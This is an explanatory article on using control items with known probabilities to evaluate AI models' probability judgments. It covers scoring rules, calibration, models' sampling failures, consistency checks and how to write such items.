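# Control items with known probabilities in evaluations of AI judgment

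## What a known-probability item is and how probability judgments are scored

A control item is a question that an evaluator adds to a test to check the test itself. The evaluator builds it so that only one answer can be right. Psychologists use control items in perception experiments, and survey researchers use them in questionnaires. They also suit evaluations in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model has to state a probability or give a verdict, for example on whether a company will default on its debts or which of two essays is better. These are the substantive items, the questions the evaluation exists to ask, and they are hard to mark because nobody knows the correct answers.

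Suppose a model estimates a 12% chance that a certain company will default within a year, and the company survives. Its survival fits an estimate of 3% or 30% about as well as it fits 12%. Waiting longer won't show which estimate was right, because that company goes through that year only once. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* explains that learning the true chance of rain on one particular day would require rewinding time and replaying that day repeatedly. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring football predictions, likewise states that forecasters of real events never learn the true probabilities.

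A known-probability item is a control item whose correct probability the evaluator can compute exactly from how the item was made. An example is a question about the chance of rolling a six on a fair die, which is 1/6 regardless of what is rolled.

A probability judgment is correct only relative to certain information. Someone who hears that a fair die landed on an even number should put the chance of a six at 1/3, while someone who can see the die should say 0 or 1. For a control item, that information is whatever the item provides, so the item has no correct answer until the evaluator decides what to show the model.

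### Three kinds of control

The simplest control items state the chances outright. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, introduced a set of 365 such items, which restate 92 problems in different forms. An easy one gives the probability of an event A as about 0.105 and asks whether A is true; a model that returns probabilities should put 0.105 on "true". Harder ones give counts instead of probabilities, or need Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence). These items test whether a model can read the chances, do the arithmetic and report the result, but not whether it can judge an unfamiliar situation. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, make this distinction when discussing BLInD, an earlier benchmark that gives the model the probabilities it needs and asks for a calculation. They class that task as probabilistic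 reasoning, separate from a model's own uncertainty about an outcome.

Their own benchmark uses items from simulated worlds, where the evaluator writes the rules and hides them from the model. One item is a short credit memo about an invented healthcare company in a recession, with strong cash flow, limited access to refinancing and three customers who bring in 80.7% of its revenue. The model must estimate the probability that the company will default within a year, which is exactly 0.123 under the simulation's rules. To find the pattern, the model has only other memos and their outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) also sets forecasting questions in simulated worlds.

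Null items contain nothing to detect. For example, an evaluator might give a judge model (an AI model that grades other models' work) two identical answers and ask which is better. The correct verdict is that they do not differ.

### Judging a probability and sampling from it

"How likely is a six?" tests a model's probability judgment, while "Roll a die and tell me the result" tests its ability to sample. A model samples well only if each face turns up in about a sixth of many separate calls. Language models can judge probabilities well and still sample very badly.

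Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a distribution with 70% on option A and 30% on option B. The model returned 70 and 30 when asked to describe the distribution, but it answered A in all 200 calls that asked for a single draw. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.03 for descriptions and at least 0.43 for each of the eight prompts that asked for samples. Heads came up 85% of the time when they asked for a fair coin flip.

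Newer and larger models still have this problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per call, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and server D 0.1% of the time. An attacker who noticed this and targeted D would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if each server were equally likely to be inspected. Strong models could identify equal probabilities as the best policy, and could turn a random number supplied in the prompt into a draw from a requested distribution, but they lacked their own source of randomness. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models passed none of the tests when they had to produce each number in a separate call.

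The error is in the model's output probabilities, before any random draw. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time to a small open model, which then put a probability of 0.678 on answering "heads". Special training reduced that to 0.041. Training can therefore narrow the gap, but an evaluator cannot assume that a given model's developers have done this. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, list failure to match a specified distribution separately from confidence that does not track correctness.

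An evaluator who wants to test a model's judgment should ask it to state a probability. If the evaluator instead asks a yes-or-no question a hundred times and takes the share of "yes" answers as the model's probability, the result also depends on how the model samples. A model that would put an event at 70% may say "yes" every time, and a model that cannot simulate fair die rolls may still state sound probabilities. Jang and colleagues found that asking directly also worked better for opinion surveys. A single request for the distribution of public answers came within 0.22 of the real survey results, while simulating respondents one by one missed by 0.46.

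### Brier score and log loss

On a real question, the evaluator has to wait for the outcome and compare the stated probability with it. If q is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the Brier score is the squared difference, (q − y)², averaged over items. Lower is better. *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023) gives two examples from GPT-4's forecasts. A probability of 0.9 for something that happened scores 0.01, and 0.6 for something that did not happen scores 0.36.

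Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what occurred. If the model gave an event probability q, its loss is −ln q if the event happened and −ln(1 − q) if it did not. An answer of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 when the event happens and 2.303 when it does not. An answer of 0 or 1 that turns out wrong has an infinite loss.

Published Brier scores follow different conventions. Some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, and MacKay flips the sign so that higher is better. All the Brier scores here use the single squared difference.

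Both measures are strictly proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines these as rules under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the distribution they actually believe. Many reasonable-looking rules don't meet this definition. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the absolute difference between q and y as an example. If an event has probability 0.8, a forecaster who says 0.8 loses 0.32 on average under that rule, while one who says 1 loses only 0.20, so exaggerating improves the expected score.

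### Avoidable and irreducible loss

A known probability makes it possible to split the expected loss in two. Let p be the true probability and q the answer. With probability p the event happens and the Brier loss is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the loss is q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying out gives p − 2pq + q², since the two terms in pq² cancel. Adding and subtracting p² then gives

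expected Brier loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible uncertainty, which depends only on the item. The second term is the avoidable loss, which depends on the model's answer and is zero when q = p. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) derives the same formula for forecasting contests, where the first term is the same for every contestant.

A model that gives a fair coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads has made no error, but its Brier score is still 0.25. If an event has a probability of 0.8 and the model answers 0.9, its expected Brier score is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, of which only the 0.01 comes from the model's error. Adding controls to an evaluation can therefore change the average Brier score even when the model answers every control perfectly.

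Log loss splits the same way. Its irreducible part is the Shannon entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its avoidable part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Dai and colleagues describe the divergence as the part of the log loss that a model could still avoid, and use it as their main measure of probability quality. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the general form, in which each scoring rule has its own entropy and divergence. Under log loss, the entropy for p = 0.8 is 0.500, and an answer of 0.9 adds a divergence of 0.044.

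The choice between the two measures matters most for extreme answers, as the figures for an event with p = 0.8 make plain:

| Answer q | Brier loss if it happens | Brier loss if it does not | Expected Brier loss | Avoidable part | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.193 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.044 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | infinite |

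If the true probability is 0.9, an answer of 1 has a smaller squared error than an answer of 0.5, but its KL divergence is infinite. The two measures also differ when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. Overstating a probability by 0.1 always raises the expected Brier score by 0.01. The KL divergence, however, is about 0.020 for an answer of 0.6 when the truth is 0.5, and about 0.081 for an answer of 0.11 when the truth is 0.01. An evaluator who cares about rare disasters will want KL divergence, along with a rule, set in advance, for scoring answers of exactly 0 or 1, since a single such answer can make the average infinite.

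### Why a control is scored against p

A control's one advantage over a real question is that its probability is known. An evaluator loses this advantage by having a computer roll the die and marking the model's answer against the result, as if the control were a real question.

Suppose an event has probability p = 0.8, and one model answers 0.8 while another answers 0.9. When the event happens, the first model's squared error is 0.04 and the second's is only 0.01. Scoring against a single outcome therefore ranks the worse answer first 80% of the time. Scoring against p gives errors of 0 and 0.01, whatever the outcome.

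Averaging over many items reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. MacKay considers a forecaster who is off by 0.1 on events whose true probability is 0.5. The error adds an average of 0.01 to the loss per question, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.1, ten times as much. After 100 questions this forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities, and it takes 400 questions to bring that down to 2%. Aldous gets much the same answer from a contest of 100 fair-coin questions, adding up the losses instead of averaging them. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25.0. A contestant who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected total of 26 and beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Few evaluators will want to use 400 questions as controls, but if they score answers against the true probability p instead of the outcome, the first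 question is enough to show an error of 0.1 in full.

The remaining luck comes from the model, whose answer may change between runs. Porcedda put each item to the models ten times, averaged the ten answers to get q, and took the absolute difference between q and p. Averaging makes the result steadier but can hide scatter. For example, answers of 0.3 and 0.7 to a fair-coin question average to 0.5, the correct answer. Absolute error is safe to use with a known p because it is zero only when q equals p, but it is a bad rule for scoring answers against outcomes because it rewards exaggeration.

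### Calibration and the base-rate forecaster

Many evaluations of probability judgments report calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated model gives 70%, about 70% occur. The common summary is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average answer and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

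expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |share that happened in bin b − average answer in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n the number overall. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which evaluates AI forecasts of real events, uses ten bins, and explains that the exact quantity is out of reach because nobody can observe the true conditional probabilities.

The binned figure can be too low. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can conceal opposite errors within a bin. If a model says 0.5 for equal numbers of events with true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, about half of the events will happen and the bin will look perfectly calibrated, even though every answer is off by 0.2.

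The binned estimate can also be too high because, as *V-ECE* (2026) notes, noise makes it positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. If a model correctly answers 0.5 for each of ten fair coins in one bin, the expected gap between its answer and the share of heads is about 0.12, because ten flips usually don't split evenly.

A deeper problem is that, even when calibration is measured perfectly, a model can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. In the simulated credit world of Dai and colleagues, 21.1% of companies default. A model that says 0.211 for every company, without reading any memos, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a lender decide which companies to avoid. In dynomight's coin-flip example, someone who always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who predicts 0% or 100% every time and is always right.

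The base-rate forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that are more likely. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) describes a standard way to separate calibration from discrimination. The average Brier score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on how common each outcome is. The base-rate forecaster scores zero on both miscalibration and discrimination. Resin also shows that judging a method by calibration alone can mislead. An earlier paper had recommended a method for adjusting the probabilities of image classifiers because of its low calibration error. On one standard image set, the method cut miscalibration to about a seventh of its former level, but it also lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 89.0% and more than doubled the Brier score.

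Known-probability items can reveal a forecaster that always answers with the base rate, because each answer is compared with the true probability for that item. The healthcare company's correct figure was 0.123, so an answer of 0.211 is wrong by 0.088 even if it fits the average well. This works only if the true probabilities vary. If every item is a fair coin, a model that reads each item carefully will give the same answers as one that always answers 0.5.

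### The chance ceiling

Some evaluations ask for a verdict instead of a probability and count the correct verdicts. Chance limits this score too. The best policy is to name the likelier outcome, which is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The average of this probability over the items is the chance ceiling, which statisticians call the Bayes accuracy. It is the highest expected accuracy anyone can reach with the information the items provide. The ceiling is 1/2 for calling a fair coin, 5/6 for saying whether a die will show a six, and 0.877 for the healthcare company, where the best verdict is "no default".

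The ceiling is lower when the item gives less information. In one of the worlds that Dai and colleagues built, an AI worker may have hidden a secret letter in a file name. When the memo gives the secret letter, the ceiling is 98.1%. It drops to 92.6% when the memo gives only a range of about four letters, and to 85.5% when the range is about eight.

A model can score above the ceiling by luck, just as someone guessing ten coin flips will sometimes get eight right. To remove the luck, Dai and colleagues score each verdict by its true probability of being correct, so "no default" scores 0.877 whether or not the simulated company defaulted. This expected accuracy can never exceed the ceiling, but it is a coarse measure. On an item with p = 0.8, a model that assigns a probability of 0.51 and one that assigns 0.99 give the same verdict and both score 0.8.

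## What known-probability items can reveal about a model

Known-probability items take time to write and run, so an evaluator should first identify the faults they could catch. The faults that matter would also spoil the answers to the substantive items, and five of these are likely.

The model may misread the response format. It may give its confidence in its own verdict when asked for the probability that a company will default, so the evaluator records "no default, 90% sure" as a 90% chance of default. The program that extracts the number from the model's reply, called the parser, may be broken. The model may be unable to turn stated chances into a probability. It may be overconfident where no information exists, favoring one of two outcomes that the item makes equally likely. Or its answer may depend on how the evaluator words the question.

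| Fault | Control item that would expose it | Correct answer | Suspicious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread format | A bag holds 1 red ball and 9 blue ones. How likely is a red draw? | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Broken parser | How likely is a six on a fair die? | 0.167 | 1, taken from "1 in 6" |
| Inability to use stated chances | 1% of parts are faulty. A test flags 90% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones. How likely is a flagged part to be faulty? | 0.083 | 0.9 |
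| Overconfidence without information | A computer picks one of two names at random. How likely is the first? | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sensitivity to wording | The same bag of balls, described in counts, in percentages and in a table | The same each time | Different each time |

None of the suspicious answers would look odd on a real question, where 0.9 could be a sincere forecast. Some of these faults have cheaper tests, such as checking a parser on a few dozen invented replies without calling the model. But invented replies contain only the phrasings that the evaluator thought of, while a control item tests the whole process on replies that the model actually writes.

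### One problem, three response types

Sys1Cal-v1, the set of 365 items that Porcedda published in September 2026, shows that current models have such faults. It tests Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities instead of text. The company promises that these probabilities are calibrated, but Porcedda found no public test of that promise.

The 92 underlying problems come in six families: stated probabilities, frequencies from counts, compound probability, conditional probability, Bayes' rule, and a series of Bayesian updates. Each problem appears in several equivalent versions. For example, one version of a problem describes a collection of 800 objects called zors and 200 called nifs, and asks whether an object drawn at random is a zor. Another version multiplies both counts by 100, and a third puts counts of 40 and 10 in a table. The probability is 0.8 in all three. Some problems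 also have versions written in prose or with irrelevant details added.

Jev can answer in three ways. A "Noul" response gives the probability that a statement is true. A "Choice" response divides the probability among listed options, here "False" and "True". A "Score" response spreads the probability over ten levels from "completely false" to "completely true". Porcedda numbered these levels from 0 to 1 in equal steps and took the average. All three should therefore equal the true probability p.

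The measure, overlap, is 1 minus the absolute difference between p and the answer q. Porcedda also ran SemIf, an open-source model that gives only Choice responses, and measured how much a model's answers differed between two versions of the same problem.

| Response type | Mean overlap with the truth | Mean error | Mean gap between two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Noul | 0.918 | 0.082 | 0.044 |
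| Jev, Score | 0.886 | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Jev, Choice | 0.764 | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| SemIf, Choice | 0.629 | 0.371 | 0.117 |

An overlap of 0.764 is only slightly higher than the 0.75 a model would get by answering 0.5 to every item if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The first three rows use the same model and problems, so the response type, not weak arithmetic, must explain why Choice did so much worse than Noul. An evaluator who put all the substantive questions to Jev as Choice questions, with no controls, would probably have blamed Jev's judgment. With controls, the evaluator could have switched to Noul before collecting any results. The gaps between versions also help in interpreting small differences. If rewording a problem moves a Noul answer by 0.044 on average, a difference of three or four points between two substantive questions means little.

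Porcedda gives an example of the loss such an error could cause. An automated system loses 100 if it acts on a wrong verdict and 45 if it refers the case to a person. With a Choice answer of 0.632, acting as if the statement were true has the lowest expected loss, 36.8. If the probability is really 0.400, that action has an expected loss of 60, and the system should act as if the statement were false.

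### Does Jev have a hidden "I don't know"?

The Choice errors follow a pattern. When the true probability is 0.5 or more, Jev tends to put a very high probability on "True". Porcedda's explanation is that Jev really divides its probability among three answers: true (T), false (F) and uncertain (U). A Choice question with two options has no place for the uncertain share, so Jev drops it and scales up the other two:

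Choice answer for "True" = T / (T + F) = T / (1 − U).

Porcedda took T from the Score responses and assumed U = T^α × (1 − T)^β. The best fit had α = 0.530 and β = 1.011. When T is 0.5, this gives U = 0.34 and a Choice answer of 0.5/0.66 = 0.76, so a fair coin would appear 76% likely to land heads.

The fitted curve explains 83% of the variance in the Choice answers. Inverting the curve to recover T from a Choice answer raises the mean overlap from 0.764 to 0.880. Porcedda also treated the answer as a range from T to T + U and scored it by the distance from p to the nearest point in the range, which raised the mean overlap to 0.931.

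These results are good evidence that the distortion is regular enough to correct, but much weaker evidence for a hidden "I don't know". Porcedda fitted the curve and measured the improvement on the same items. With two exponents and 365 items, this probably overstates the improvement only slightly, but a proper test would fit the curve on some problems and score it on others.

The score for ranges is a bigger problem because it favors wide ranges. A range from 0 to 1 would have a perfect overlap on every item. Porcedda's ranges were 0.292 wide on average, and the paper warns that wider ranges score more easily. If the true probabilities were spread evenly, a model that ignored the questions and always gave a range of that width centered on 0.5 would have an average overlap of 0.875, compared with 0.75 for always answering 0.5.

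Simpler causes could also produce the pattern. Jev may tend to choose the word "True", or the last option, which is "True" in Porcedda's sample item. Swapping the two options, and offering "uncertain" as a third, would help separate these explanations. Porcedda calls the account observational and does not claim to have proved it. An evaluator doesn't need to settle the question, because the controls have already shown which response type to avoid.

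### Naming an outcome and judging its chance

Many alarming results about language models and chance do not concern the probabilities that models state. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), for example, examines the probabilities that a model assigns to the next word before it writes anything. In one prompt, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model must supply the color of the marble taken. GPT-4o assigned red a probability of 99.7%, but the correct figure is just over 50%.

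Across about 200,000 problems on subjects such as marbles, trees and random numbers, the models also showed biases unrelated to the probabilities. GPT-4o-mini often picked the first option in the prompt, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, often picked the second. Lovering and colleagues also cite work on coin flips from the same year, in which models favored heads and the outcome mentioned first in the prompt.

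A later rerun in Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) found similar habits in newer models. GPT-5.2 always favored the more numerous marble, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always favored the first one listed. The test covered GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only with reasoning off, because OpenAI does not release their word probabilities when reasoning is on. Kensho also compared the original models with simple strategies, using a distance measure where 0 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.40, slightly better than putting all the probability on the more likely marble (0.47) but worse than assigning the probabilities at random (0.27).

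These prompts, though, ask a model to name a marble rather than say how likely each one is. Always naming the more numerous marble is the best policy for guessing correctly. This policy becomes a fault when an evaluator treats the probabilities the model assigns to words as its estimate of what is in the bag, or needs the model to produce realistic variety.

Studies from 2026 ask models directly for random draws. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. Nearly all of them failed when each draw was a separate call. They did a little better when they had to write 1,000 draws in a single reply, probably because they could see their earlier numbers and compensate. The best model passed on 40% of the distributions, and the median was 7%.

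*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 problems, ranging from named distributions to short programs and shuffled lists. It compared 100 separate draws from each model on each problem with 10,000 correct ones. A model failed a problem only if a statistical test found a mismatch so large that correct draws would produce it less than once in 10,000 attempts. Even by this lenient standard, no model passed more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%, while a much smaller open model, Qwen-3.5-2B, passed 17.7%. Reasoning before answering helped somewhat.

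Models' difficulty in sampling from a requested distribution seems to come largely from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues tested three small models before and after this training, and all three got worse. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.54. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

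Because of poor sampling, evaluators should not let a language model make the random choices when building a test, even if they only ask for stated probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, six models were told to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four positions. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, so a test-taker who always chose C would have got more than half of the questions right.

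### Do current models judge stated chances well?

A model that samples badly may still judge well, but evaluators should not assume so, especially with small models. Arabi and colleagues found that the very small model Qwen2.5-1.5B could name the type and parameters of a requested distribution for at least 90% of targets in five of the six families they tried. But when it had to write out the probability of each outcome, its lists were as wrong as its random draws. Repeating that a distribution is binomial with ten trials is much easier than calculating the probability of seven successes.

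*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) tested judgment directly with 1,728 questions about dice events and their opposites. One asks for the chance that eight rolls of a ten-sided die add up to more than 15. Gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google, had to give an intuitive number without any working. Its answers correlated with the true probabilities (0.80), but the mean squared error was 0.060, equivalent to a typical miss of about 0.25. Its answers improved significantly when it could reason first and saw each question together with its opposite.

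The reported failures of large current models, by contrast, mostly concern random draws, or word probabilities with reasoning switched off. A strong model that reasons before answering should be able to do the arithmetic for a die or a bag of balls. If it gets an easy control wrong, the evaluator should suspect the prompt, the response format or the parser before the model's arithmetic.

Such a model can still state bad probabilities on real questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which asks models how confident they are in their answers to 200 multiple-choice questions, found that newer models are not always better calibrated. It also warns that a stated probability may partly reflect the prompt's wording or how the model follows instructions, instead of its real uncertainty. Known-probability items in the same format can help separate these effects from the model's real uncertainty. If a model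 answers 0.95 when the correct probability is 0.7, both on questions about drawing balls from a bag and on real questions, the format is a likely cause. If it answers the bag questions correctly and is overconfident only on the real ones, the evaluator can take the overconfidence more seriously.

### The objection that a coin toss is a bad question

Professional writers of forecasting questions would reject most controls. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the forecasting company FutureSearch built to write questions and filter out weak ones. One filter is a prompt written in the voice of an administrator at Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its example of a bad question is whether a coin will come up heads, because a forecaster can only give the base rate.

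The prompt describes a question about the price of Bitcoin as acceptable, because a forecaster has to look up option prices and derive a probability from them. A question about a contested election is better, because more work on polls and trends keeps improving the forecast. A good question should also leave room for disagreement, so that two good forecasters might differ by 20 percentage points without either being clearly wrong.

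This is sound advice for a test of forecasting skill. Bosse and colleagues wanted questions that separate better forecasters from worse ones, and theirs did. On the 1,499 questions that remained after filtering, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. On a coin toss, all three could answer 0.5 and get the same score, so even a thousand tosses would not show which of them forecasts elections best.

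But control items serve a different purpose, for which it helps that the answer leaves no room for disagreement. If a forecaster is 20 points off on a fair coin, one question is enough to show that the forecaster is wrong. Dai and colleagues hope others will use their simulated worlds in a similar way, to test evaluation methods before applying them where the truth is unavailable.

Passing a control item is limited evidence of good judgment. A model that correctly gives a coin a 0.5 chance of heads may still forecast elections badly, and a strong model can solve a disguised probability puzzle by formula. Failures are more informative than passes. The value of controls also depends on how much could go wrong in the evaluation. An evaluator who asks one well-tested model for a percentage, in a format that has worked before, will learn little from another question about drawing marbles from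 a bag. Controls are more useful to someone comparing eight models with a new parser and two response types, because errors could arise in many more places.

### Checking answers against each other

The main alternative, which needs no known probabilities, is to ask logically related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) develops ten such checks. The simplest, negation, requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another requires the same answer to two wordings of one question. A third requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both A and B.

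They measured each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities. If the model gives a to an event and b to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

When b = 1 − a, the bracket equals 1 and the profit is zero. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues set for a failure. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give a profit of 0.057, because the same error earns a bettor more when the probabilities are near 0 and 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs based on prediction-market questions.

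These checks have the advantage of working on the substantive items themselves, long before anyone knows the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 such checks from questions about events up to 2028. Some checks also track accuracy. Across the forecasters they tested, violations of the third check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For violations of the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

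An inconsistency proves that something is wrong, and even sets a minimum for the error. Suppose the true probability is p. The amount by which the two answers miss a total of 1 is

a + b − 1 = (a − p) + (b − (1 − p)),

which is the sum of the two individual errors. If the answers add up to 1.1, the sizes of the two errors must total at least 0.1. There is no corresponding maximum, since errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that gives a six a probability of 0.3, and any other number 0.7, passes the check perfectly while missing both probabilities by 0.13. A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation and rewording checks without reading the questions.

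Making a model's answers more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy particular consistency checks. It became more consistent on those checks but did not reliably become more accurate. Zhu and colleagues used dice, so they could compare adjusted answers directly with the true probabilities. They divided each answer by the total for its pair, which cut the average inconsistency from 0.130 to 0.002, but the mean squared error rose slightly, from 0.060 to 0.065.

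*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev's consistency on 160 text items with three possible labels each, such as whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers asked Jev whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, and which of the three was right. Jev's Noul answers to a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but they were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce.

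Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, missed by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and by 0.293 when Li and colleagues read them from the first word of its answer. In 196 of 480 pairs, the first-word method gave "no" as the more likely answer to both the statement and its negation. The size of the problem evidently depends on the model as well as the method, because Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which GPT-5's answers to such pairs were almost perfectly consistent.

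Their checks also found the same disagreement between Jev's response types as Porcedda did. For the same label, Noul and Choice answers differed by 0.091 on average. Consistency alone cannot show which response type is more accurate, and here it could easily mislead an evaluator. Jev's three Noul answers added up to 1.14 on average, while its Choice answers always add up to exactly 1 because the format forces them to. An evaluator with only these results might reasonably prefer Choice, the response type that was furthest from the truth on Sys1Cal-v1. The two studies used different tasks, so the ranking could change on text items like these. The evaluator could test this by adding a few items with known probabilities, written in the style of the substantive questions.

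## Writing items whose probability is known exactly

Writing a known-probability item takes five steps: defining the random process, calculating the probability, writing the text, checking the text against the process, and keeping the answer where the model cannot read it. The steps are the same whether the item fully describes its random experiment or comes from a simulated world with hidden rules.

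### Five steps for a drawer of socks

In *Intern-Decision*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their own small decision models on fully described experiments. Like Jev, these models return a probability for each listed option instead of text. In one item, a drawer holds six red socks and four blue ones. Someone removes three red socks and then draws one of the rest at random. The model has to predict the color of the drawn sock.

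The evaluator should define the process before writing any prose, preferably as a short program. For the drawer, the definition includes the starting counts, the removal of three red socks, and a draw in which every remaining sock is equally likely. Writing a program forces the evaluator to specify the probability of drawing each sock, which a story can omit without anyone noticing.

Three red socks and four blue ones remain, so the probability of drawing a blue one is 4/7. Zhu, Xu and colleagues kept all their answers as exact fractions, which let them check that the probabilities of the options added up to exactly 1. Exact arithmetic also prevents errors at thresholds. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a case that should exactly meet a cutoff can land on the wrong side of it. Dai and colleagues avoided this in their peer-review world by storing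 scores as whole numbers of tenths.

A simulation of 10,000 draws would typically miss 4/7 by about half a percentage point, so simulation is a poor substitute for calculation. It is still a good way to check the calculation. If a separately written simulation gives 0.43 instead of about 0.57, the evaluator has probably calculated the chance of red by mistake.

The third step is to write the text, including a question that asks for the right quantity. "What color is the selected sock?" works for a decision model, which returns probabilities for both colors, but a chat model would probably reply "blue". The evaluator should ask a chat model for the probability that the sock is blue. Dai and colleagues also told chat models, "Even when reject is more likely, return the probability of accept". This guards against a model reporting its confidence in its own verdict.

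The evaluator can check the text by asking someone who has not seen the program to reconstruct the process from it. If the text mentions removing "some" red socks, the reader cannot recover the number. If it calls the drawer "mostly blue now", it reveals part of what the model is supposed to work out. Software can handle the more mechanical checks. Zhu, Xu and colleagues confirmed that every probability lay between 0 and 1, that the options in each question matched those in the answer key, and that no two items shared an identifier. Rerunning their program reproduced the questions and answers byte for byte.

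Finally, they kept the fractions and derivations in a separate file that no model received. They also did not use the items to train their models, adjust the models' probabilities or choose which version to release. Any of these uses would have tuned the models to the control items.

### Why each item appears in two orders

The full set has 96 items covering 24 types of experiment, from dice and lottery tickets to repeated medical-style tests and a gambler who plays until going broke. Each type has two settings with different numbers or rules, and each setting appears twice, with the options in opposite orders.

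The reversed copies expose a preference for a position in the list. Kensho found that some models' errors followed the order of the options while others followed the larger number, and a single version of an item cannot separate the two. Suppose a model puts blue at 0.65 when blue comes first and at 0.49 when it comes second. The average is 0.57, almost exactly the correct 4/7, so the model has read the drawer's contents correctly, but the order of the options moves its answer by 16 percentage points. The same shift could affect every substantive item that lists options. Because the two copies are not independent tests, Zhu, Xu and colleagues count 48 pairs rather than 96 separate trials.

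They tested their largest model before and after temperature scaling, an adjustment that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by the same rule. The adjustment, which they had fitted on other data, reduced the average Brier score from 0.628 to 0.550, compared with 0.595 for Jev. These scores look high because they add the squared errors for all the options. Even a perfect answer to their die item scores 5/6. The irreducible part of the score is the same for every model, so the whole drop of 0.078 is a reduction in avoidable error.

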